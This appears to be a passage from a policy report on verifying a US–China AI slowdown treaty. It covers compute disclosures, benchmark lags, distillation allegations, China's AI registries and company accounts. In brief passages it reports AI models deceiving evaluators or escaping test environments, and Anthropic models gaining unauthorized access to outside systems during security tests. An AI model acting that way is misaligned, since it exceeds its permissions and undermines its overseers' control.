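| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800 | 2.788 million |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | not given | 2,016 H800 | not given |
| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | 7.5 trillion, added to an earlier model | 512 H800 | 258,048, for one stage |
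| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | not given | not given | 2.1 million (H100) |

The chip-hours MiniMax reported are exactly what 512 chips would log running continuously for three weeks, so they add nothing to the chip count and duration it also gave. Outsiders can't do this calculation for ERNIE 4.5. DeepSeek was unusually open about V3, but it could be less open about its next model.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper on R1, a model the company had built on V3. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at about $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. Peer reviewers could question the method and ask for more detail, but they do not visit data centers or audit invoices.

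In January 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers alone, nearly 300 times the V3 figure. The two numbers can both be right, since the same servers were also used to run experiments, train other models and answer users' questions. DeepSeek's report is useful for considering a limit on the size of a single training run, but not a limit on a country's total stock of chips, which would concern the larger number.

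### How far behind the tests put them

In April 2026, CAISI tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two were not public, which makes it much harder for a developer to train on their questions.

To combine the scores, the testers borrowed a method from research on school exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

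**1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))**

The testers estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 39% of the time. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

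V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI reran one of them, a public set of hard science questions, and got the same score as DeepSeek, so the company does not seem to have invented its results. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on the science questions, but 44% to 78% on an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages. DeepSeek may have picked tests on which its model does well, or answers to public questions may have ended up in the model's training data.

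CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and outsiders cannot repeat its unpublished tests. But because the weights are public, others can run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

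| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, 2026 | V4 Pro | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | best Chinese models, dozens of tests | about 6.5 months |

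In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about four months. By late November, it estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed thought the gap could reach nine months.

Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores instead of dates and reached a more dramatic conclusion. Its analyst put the American lead at a record low of 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But when the leading models all score above 80 on a test, a better model has little room to score much higher. V4 Pro was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the science questions but 34 points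 behind on the programming test.

The estimates disagree by several months, but testers produce them quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights were due. The two institutes gave the model ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack once. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

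The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers called the results preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Still, they had a fair idea of the model's hacking ability within a week, compared with four years for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

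### What the reports leave out about training data

A model's weights and technical report may not reveal that some of its ability came from another company's model. American officials say this has happened on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models through distillation in April 2026. Three agencies followed in September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

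In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through proxy services and shared subscriptions, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

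Anthropic had already said in February that Chinese developers held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of text can matter a lot at the end of training. DeepSeek used one of its own R1 models to teach V3 to reason during post-training, which took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training.

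The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first versions of V3 and R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5's outputs for later updates of those models, but it can't have used them for the original V3, whose cost the agencies call misleading. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have been used for it.

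A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, describing distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Defending the technique does not settle whether the six companies used it on American models. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

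Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a Chinese model was distilled from an American one. Testers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar answers from two models are only suggestive, since both models may have learned from the same web pages. The best evidence is probably in the American companies' account records, but those may trace use only as far as a foreign middleman. Lawyers quoted in Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* expected conclusive proof to be hard to gather. For now, people in other countries have to decide whether to trust American companies about their logs or Chinese companies about their training data.

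The dispute also affects the argument about slowing down. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models will look better than the country's own research and chips could make them. But a company that learns mainly from American models would struggle to get far ahead of them, so an American slowdown would slow it too. Officials who stress how much China copies therefore weaken the case that it would race ahead alone. Some American researchers, including Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but does not explain most of their recent progress. If they are right, those companies could keep advancing while the United States paused.

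### Models that stay inside

All these tests cover models that outsiders can use, so they would understate what China has if a company kept a better model for itself.

Most Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours. Exceptions include Alibaba's largest model as of September 2025, Qwen3-Max, which the company offered only through its own services. The House Homeland Security Committee regards open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that a "monetization phase" has begun. If companies decide they can earn more by charging for access, or if Beijing requires the strongest models to be closed, fewer weights will be available. Outsiders could still test a closed model that is on sale, as the two institutes tested Kimi K3, but the company could then treat inspectors differently from other customers.

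A model that nobody outside can use is harder to account for. Let *L* be the lag in months between the two countries' public models, and let *h* be how long each country's developers use a model internally before releasing it. The lag between the best models they actually have is then

**L + *h*(US) − *h*(China)**

Suppose *L* is eight months and developers in both countries wait two months before releasing a model. The real lag is then also eight months. If the Chinese developers waited six months instead, the real lag would be four months. They would have to hold each model back for ten months to be secretly level with the Americans. These waiting times are invented, and American developers also withhold models.

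A ten-month wait would hurt a company that is behind, because a model that might impress customers today would look ordinary after several more American releases. This gives Chinese companies, though not state laboratories, a good reason to show their best work early, as long as they are behind and need customers.

Such reasoning may not reassure people in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that many Americans still suspect a secret Chinese advantage, even though tests have put Chinese models behind American ones all year. She thinks the fear is more psychological than technical. The missile gap is a reason to take her seriously, because the Soviet lead that Americans feared did not exist. But the Soviet Union did hide a biological weapons program inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization.

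An agreement would make the inference weaker. Companies that release models today have no treaty to violate, but a company that broke one would have a reason not to release the forbidden model. Outsiders might notice if a developer that had been releasing a major model every few months suddenly stopped, but a company obeying an agreement to slow down would stop too.

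## What China's registries and official statistics disclose

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first file it with the government, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis of these records, points out that the United States has no comparable list. Outsiders can use China's list to find developers they have never heard of. Whether it would also help them detect a treaty violation depends on which models the law covers and how much of each filing the government withholds.

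### Three filing duties

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, set up the first registry for recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees. The rules governing these algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, according to *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). They apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Chinese law firm Guantao advises companies to read these terms broadly, because they could cover almost any service that gives information to the public.

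In late 2022 the government extended the duty to synthetic media such as deepfakes. The new rules covered companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to users. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business customers, as Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reported. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the system in 2024.)

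The generative AI filing came with the Interim Measures of 2023. The text of the measures only repeats the older filing duty, but officials built a second, much stricter procedure, in which a company gives them test accounts before launch and may have to retrain its model several times before they accept it. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Fangda, says that generative products still need both filings. An app that only calls a model already on file can use a simpler local registration in place of the generative AI filing.

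| Duty | Who must file | When | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Providers that can influence public opinion | Within ten working days after launch | Self-assessment, sources of training data | A short description |
| Synthetic media | The same, plus suppliers of the technology | Much the same | Much the same | A short description |
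| Generative AI | Providers of such services to the mainland public | Before launch | Self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, access to the model | Name, developer, province, number, date |
| Local registration | Apps that call a filed model | When the app serves the public | Who runs the app and which model it calls | Name of the model and a number |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filings therefore grew by two-thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa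 registrados en el país* (2026) notes that neither total is a count of models or companies.

### One entry and the file behind it

The video site Youku posts the public part of its filings on its own website. Youku's notice for its search algorithm has seven fields.

| Field | What Youku wrote, in brief |
|---|---|
| Name | Youku information retrieval algorithm |
| Type | Retrieval and filtering |
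| Filing number | 110108381509704220013 |
| Basic principle | Predicts which videos match the user's search words |
| Operating mechanism | Finds candidates by text matching and a neural network, checks their relevance, then mixes in some variety |
| Where Youku uses it | The search box |
| Purpose | To help users find videos quickly |

The filing number is useful because its first six digits are the administrative code for Haidian, a district of Beijing. An engineer could have guessed most of the rest of the entry. *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the first thirty entries, which the regulator published in August 2022, disclosed just as little. The social network Weibo wrote that its list of trending searches adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient", which explains little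 about how the list is produced.

Sheehan and Du learned more from the registry's user manual, which anyone could download. Its screenshots showed that companies must also name every training dataset and its source, say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The public sees none of this. The regulator apparently does not get the underlying code, although some foreign observers had assumed it did.

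Bit Wise lists five attachments to the confidential file for a generative AI service: a self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The public description can be very general. A notice from Quark, Alibaba's search app, describes its health assistant's training data only as "massive" medical and health data.

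*算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a legal study from Southwest University of Political Science and Law, criticizes China's algorithm registry for unclear rules on what companies must file and for lacking a proper disclosure mechanism.

Neither Sheehan and Du nor Bit Wise describes any item in the files that records how much compute the developer used, so even complete copies would not help American officials verify a compute cap. The files would be more useful for verifying that models are tested before release, because they include evidence that somebody examined the model before launch. But everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the examiners care most about forbidden content, so a chatbot could presumably pass on politics and still give dangerous help with viruses. Sharing the complete files would also show foreigners Beijing's lists of blocked words, which it may find more embarrassing than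 disclosing anything about safety.

### Models that never appear

Two researchers have assembled the public records into datasets. Trivium found 3,739 records in April 2025, 3,234 of them from the synthetic media registry. About 22% belonged to organizations with ties to the state, by a rough automated count. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records and DeepSeek had three, so the number of records is a poor measure of how advanced a developer is.

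In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found a more serious problem with the registries. They list families of models and generally omit new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry in the generative AI list. A company could therefore release a far more capable version without adding an entry. New entries also take two to five months to process, so even the models that are listed appear late.

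Some entries exist partly because local governments pay for them. Qian found dozens of cities offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan ($71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Growth in filings therefore partly reflects subsidies rather than growth in Chinese capability. Cities also advertise their totals. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (January 2026) announced that the capital had over 200 registered models, or 30% of the national total.

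The law leaves a larger gap, because the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude research and applications that are not offered to the public there. *企业AI备案了吗？*, a Chinese legal guide from August 2026, says that a company which builds a tool only for its own staff generally has nothing to file. Qian also lists military research and overseas operations as excluded. Publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service either, so a model that anyone can download could be missing from the registries.

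In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Some of the others were probably waiting for approval, but academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

A missing entry is weak evidence that a model does not exist, because a state laboratory that trained a forbidden model for its own use would not have to file it. The registry therefore adds almost nothing to the detection probability *d* for a secret program of this kind.

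### A framework without inspectors

China has published guidance that comes closer to what a treaty might cover. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national cybersecurity standards committee called TC260, lists three dangers that also worry American researchers: models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, before there is a product to file.

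However, the framework is only guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it does not give independent evaluators an enforceable right to monitor a model's training. The binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but only for companies that offer a service to the public. Zhao contrasted this with Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with continuing access. American law does not require this either.

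The framework is some evidence that Chinese officials take these dangers seriously, and Matt Sheehan wants the two governments to compare this kind of awareness. It may justify assuming a lower chance of cheating (*p*), at least for experiments that could get out of control. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether any Chinese developer follows its advice.

### What 1,882 exaflops means

China also publishes totals for its computing power, which reports in April 2026 put at 1,882 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, but the work in each operation depends on the precision of the numbers. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and AI developers mostly use them.

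The total is easier to picture in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table shows 1,882 exaflops divided by the H100's advertised top speed at each precision.

| Precision assumed for the total | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 28 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.9 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 950,000 |
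| 8-bit, with a mode that skips zeros | 3,958 | 475,000 |

The first result is implausibly high for China, but the other three still differ by a factor of four. If officials switched from 16-bit to 8-bit counting, the total could nearly double with no new chips, though not fully, because some older chips have no faster 8-bit mode. An analyst has to know that two figures use the same precision before comparing official totals with each other or with an independent estimate based on chips and buildings.

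Depending on how it is defined, the official computing total might also include idle chips, or leave out military sites and Chinese data centers abroad. The figures are based on chips' top speeds, which real training doesn't reach. DeepSeek's chips ran at about a third of their top speed while training V3.

Even an honest total would be too coarse to reveal a forbidden training run. If 1,882 exaflops is a 16-bit figure, 1% of it equals about 19,000 H100s, an amount that could be lost in rounding. Running at a third of their top speed, those chips could repeat V3's pre-training in about six days.

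A published total would still be useful for a cap on the whole country's stock of chips, because negotiators could start from that figure and inspectors could test it.

### What Beijing knows about its own companies

Chinese officials know much more than they publish, and the US government learns the rest only if they share it. They have the confidential files and can try a model before the public does. Under rules issued in September 2025, most network operators must also report larger cybersecurity incidents to provincial officials within four hours, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

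However, Beijing's own view of companies' algorithms is limited. Sheehan and Du cite a report that, at a meeting in the registry's early days, employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator's staff. Officials have had several years to learn since then, but in 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of filings.

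Companies also break the rules. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, with failure to file among its first targets. In the first phase it acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to the August legal guide. By the end of that April, only 1,398 services and apps nationwide had been through either procedure. The 14,000 products had broken various rules, and many may have been trivial, but many companies were evidently willing to risk breaking the rules with publicly visible services.

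Local officials might also shield a company that brings them growth and prestige. During China's campaign against smog in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Similarly, a city that has subsidized a laboratory's computing has little to gain from telling Beijing that the laboratory broke a treaty. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the paperwork. Where provincial offices do the testing, the central government may see only what they choose to send.

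This argument also has limits, because Beijing can punish a company or an official severely, and a large AI developer is much easier to watch than thousands of small apps. Local officials would probably be more willing to overlook a missed filing than a breach of a treaty that Xi Jinping had signed.

If a company broke a treaty without Beijing's knowledge, the Chinese government could deny it sincerely but falsely, as the American government could have done about the CIA's toxins. Both governments would then have an interest in finding the violation. If, for example, American intelligence had a 30% chance of detecting it and Chinese regulators, working independently, had a 60% chance, together they would have a 72% chance, provided Beijing reported what it found. If the Chinese government had ordered the violation itself, its regulators would contribute nothing and the chance of detection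 would stay at 30%.

A treaty could hold each government responsible for its companies whether or not it knew what they were doing. That would give Beijing a reason to inspect them more closely, but also a reason to keep quiet about anything it found.

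## What company accounts reveal in each country

The confidential files that Chinese developers give the internet regulator do not seem to record how much compute the developers use. Stock exchange disclosures come closer to showing this than the registries do, because investors care about the cost, but only publicly traded companies have to make them. A fair comparison is between Alibaba and Amazon, or between DeepSeek and OpenAI. Comparing DeepSeek with Amazon makes China look opaque largely because DeepSeek is a private company.

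### What capital expenditure covers

Capital expenditure is company spending on long-lived assets, which at the big technology companies are now mostly data centers and chips. Companies worldwide spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing this way, according to Epoch AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest spenders, and each reports its total capital expenditure every quarter.

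Those totals include much besides AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and Meta uses servers to select the posts and advertisements that people see. A bigger problem for a treaty monitor is that the company that buys the chips often isn't the one that trains models on them. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic has a $110 billion deal, lasting until 2036, for computing power from Amazon. Amazon's accounts include the chips it buys to serve this deal, and Anthropic's include the rent, so an analyst who added the two would count the same machines twice.

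Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses, which can be very different from what it owns. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even a large increase in capital expenditure may have little to do with training frontier models.

Alibaba's accounts have much the same strengths and gaps. In early 2025 the company promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, an average of 31.7 billion yuan a quarter. In the quarter to September 2026 its capital expenditure reached 50.48 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), up 60% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Investors could see from the quarterly reports that Alibaba was spending well ahead of its plan. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had also said that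 spending would exceed the original targets, according to cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*. In August the company sold about $10 billion of shares to help pay for the investment.

Tencent's capital expenditure was roughly $1.8 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*, while Alibaba's was about $4.5 billion. Baidu, like Alibaba, reports to regulators in both New York and Hong Kong.

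In its latest results, Alibaba Group (2026) reported that revenue from AI products had at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter in a row. Investors can see from this how well AI is selling, but not how much computing power Alibaba keeps for training its own models. Alibaba did announce in September that its next model, Qwen 4, was in training. A company may volunteer such news to impress investors, but it would be very unlikely to do so for a forbidden model.

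Large listed companies in America and China differ little in transparency. In both countries, an outsider can follow their investment but not their model training.

### From yuan to chips

Analysts sometimes try to work out from spending how much compute a company has bought. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment without the cooling. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and buildings, land and utilities for the other $12 billion. If Alibaba had spent its whole $7.5 billion on such data centers, it would have bought

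**$7.5 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ 0.2 gigawatts**

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's 14% allowance for other computing equipment, that comes to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so 0.2 gigawatts could run about 136,000 H100s.

This estimate assumes that all the money went into AI data centers, that Alibaba pays American prices, and that its chips do as much work per watt as an H100. The table uses invented alternatives to show how the estimate changes when these assumptions change.

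| Assumption | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 136,000 |
| 70% of the money goes into AI data centers | 0.14 | 95,000 |
| The same, with chips half as efficient | 0.14 | 48,000 |
| All of the money does, at $25 billion per gigawatt | 0.30 | 206,000 |

The highest result is more than four times the lowest, and an analyst could not tell from the accounts which is closer to the truth. Epoch AI warns that costs vary a lot with the hardware, the price a buyer negotiates, local wages and tax breaks. Its database consists mostly of American sites, while Alibaba designs some of its own chips, employs Chinese builders, and buys other chips in a market distorted by American export controls. Alibaba's capital expenditure also leaves out most of the computing power it rents.

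Alibaba's long-term plan is another sign that the American figure applies poorly to China. The company wants more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. Epoch AI's figure for a whole facility, cooling included, is about $30 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $600 billion. At its recent pace, Alibaba would spend about $180 billion in six years. It may intend to spend far more, rent much of the capacity, or fill part of it with ordinary servers. Or it may build much more cheaply than American companies do.

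### Laboratories that sell shares

When MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to publish prospectuses with detailed accounts of businesses that outsiders had mostly guessed about. Anthropic published a similar account in the United States when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

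The table compares the three companies. The Chinese figures come from a breakdown by Epoch AI that excludes financing costs and paper losses. The American figures come from Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 | Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 |
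|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million | $16.3 billion |
| Expenses | $314 million | $312 million | about $17.0 billion |
| Computing | $180 million | $192 million | $8.95 billion |
| Computing as a share of expenses | 57% | 62% | 53% |

Z.ai spent more than eleven dollars for every dollar it earned. The Chinese companies' prospectuses also separate spending on compute for research and development ($142 million at MiniMax and $183 million at Z.ai) from spending on compute for answering customers' questions. Outsiders could not have worked out these figures from the models, even though both companies publish most of them.

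Hong Kong's rules also require a prospectus to name large shareholders and to show how much a company depends on its biggest customers. Ownership matters to a monitor because cities may shield the laboratories they back. Investment funds of several Chinese cities were among Z.ai's backers before its listing. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the company did not name them.

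The accounts don't show how much of the research compute went into any particular model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tried to estimate it. They calculated the cost of training each released model from the number of arithmetic operations needed, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a typical rate of chip use, and compared it with the spending in the prospectuses. Final training runs came to an estimated 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%.

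These percentages are rough. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 video model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only the computing services it bought from others, because its prospectus doesn't separately report what it spent on its own research hardware. Epoch AI must also have counted something differently in its two analyses, because one gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for nine months and the other as $141 million for a full year that includes those nine months.

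Still, it is fairly clear that most of the money went on something other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu list small-scale experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never release. A forbidden model would belong in this last group, and its cost would appear in the accounts alongside that of ordinary failed experiments.

### Laboratories that don't

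OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators in June 2026, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). The filing was confidential, so the public could not read it. The company later postponed its listing. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to TVN24's *Ważna deklaracja z OpenAI. To może być przełomowy moment dla spółki*.

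The writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

Anthropic's case gives some idea of how reliable such leaks are. Before the company filed, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that it spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion and operating expenses at $12.65 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate was 7% too low for compute and 23% too low for total expenses. The larger gap may be partly because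 the leaked figures left out some accounting costs.

A private company's dealings can also become public through its suppliers' disclosures. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary written before the public filing, noted that a reported contract for Anthropic to rent compute at $1.25 billion a month had come to light in SpaceX's prospectus. A listed Chinese cloud company with a customer of that size might also have to disclose the income, though perhaps not the customer's name.

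DeepSeek and ByteDance publish no comparable accounts. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work, so it had less need to send figures to potential investors, who are a common source of leaks. Its best-known figure is still the training cost of V3, which it chose to publish. The press occasionally reports ByteDance's total revenue, but outsiders can infer little from it about the company's AI spending.

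The critics have a stronger case with unlisted companies than with listed ones. OpenAI had no more obligation to publish its accounts than DeepSeek did, yet people learned far more about OpenAI. But the difference comes more from leaks and the American companies' need for outside money than from disclosure law. It could shrink if DeepSeek also needed outside money and listed in Hong Kong. However, Chinese companies have to register overseas listings with Beijing, so the government could keep a laboratory's accounts private by blocking its listing.

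### Who can check the books

Outside readers of a Chinese prospectus rely on the auditor, and Chinese secrecy law limits what the auditor can pass on. Under rules in force since March 2023, a company that lists abroad needs official approval before it gives an auditor or a foreign regulator any document containing state secrets. Auditors' working papers from mainland China must also stay there unless officials allow them to leave. The rules cover listings in Hong Kong, and Beijing decides what counts as a state secret. A company could therefore have a military contract unknown to its investors, though American contractors also keep classified work out of their public reports.

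In 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, Beijing let US inspectors examine the work of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. This makes Alibaba's accounts easier to trust, but it does much less for companies listed only in Hong Kong, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, because the inspectors' job is to protect investors in American markets.

For private companies, the useful records are about ownership. China's company register generally names a private firm's shareholders, which is more than the public can learn in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated. A researcher could use the register to trace a new laboratory back to a university or a state fund. But since about 2022, Chinese data companies such as Wind and Qichacha have restricted what foreign users can see, and foreigners have also lost access to some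 academic and procurement records. Intelligence agencies can presumably still get company records. The restrictions do more harm to journalists and academics, whose published findings a government could cite in a dispute without exposing a spy.

### A forbidden training run in the accounts

If Z.ai secretly trained a model just over the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the run would cost about $1.6 million at the price and efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3. That is less than 1% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in six months. The bill from the cloud company would be genuine, and Z.ai would correctly record it as a research cost. An auditor checks whether a company owed and paid the money, not what the chips were computing, so accurate accounts could still conceal the breach.

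A run 100 times larger would cost about $160 million, nearly doubling Z.ai's spending on research compute for the half-year, and investors would ask about it. The same run would cost less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in half a year, and that spending had almost quadrupled in a year for ordinary commercial reasons. Accounts are therefore most likely to expose a large violation by a small company. The companies most able to train a dangerous model are big enough to do so without the cost standing out in their accounts.

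The figures also arrive late. Z.ai's prospectus came out around the turn of the year, but its detailed accounts stopped at June 2025. American companies report every quarter, while Hong Kong requires accounts only twice a year. A training run in January might not appear in published accounts until August, by which time the developer could be training the next model.

A prospectus contains more than accounts, and 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's describe risks. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in it that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic also disclosed delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns. Anyone monitoring a slowdown would want to know about such a delay, but it reflects well on Anthropic in a way that a breach of the slowdown would not. The passages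 on training quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) are general, such as the warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

Published accounts would therefore do little to raise the probability *d* of detecting violations of a rule on model training in either country, and a state laboratory with no shareholders does not have to publish any. Accounts would be more useful for enforcing a cap on the total number of chips. If Alibaba declared 50,000 chips under a treaty while reporting $7.5 billion of investment every quarter, American officials would have good reason to ask where the money had gone.

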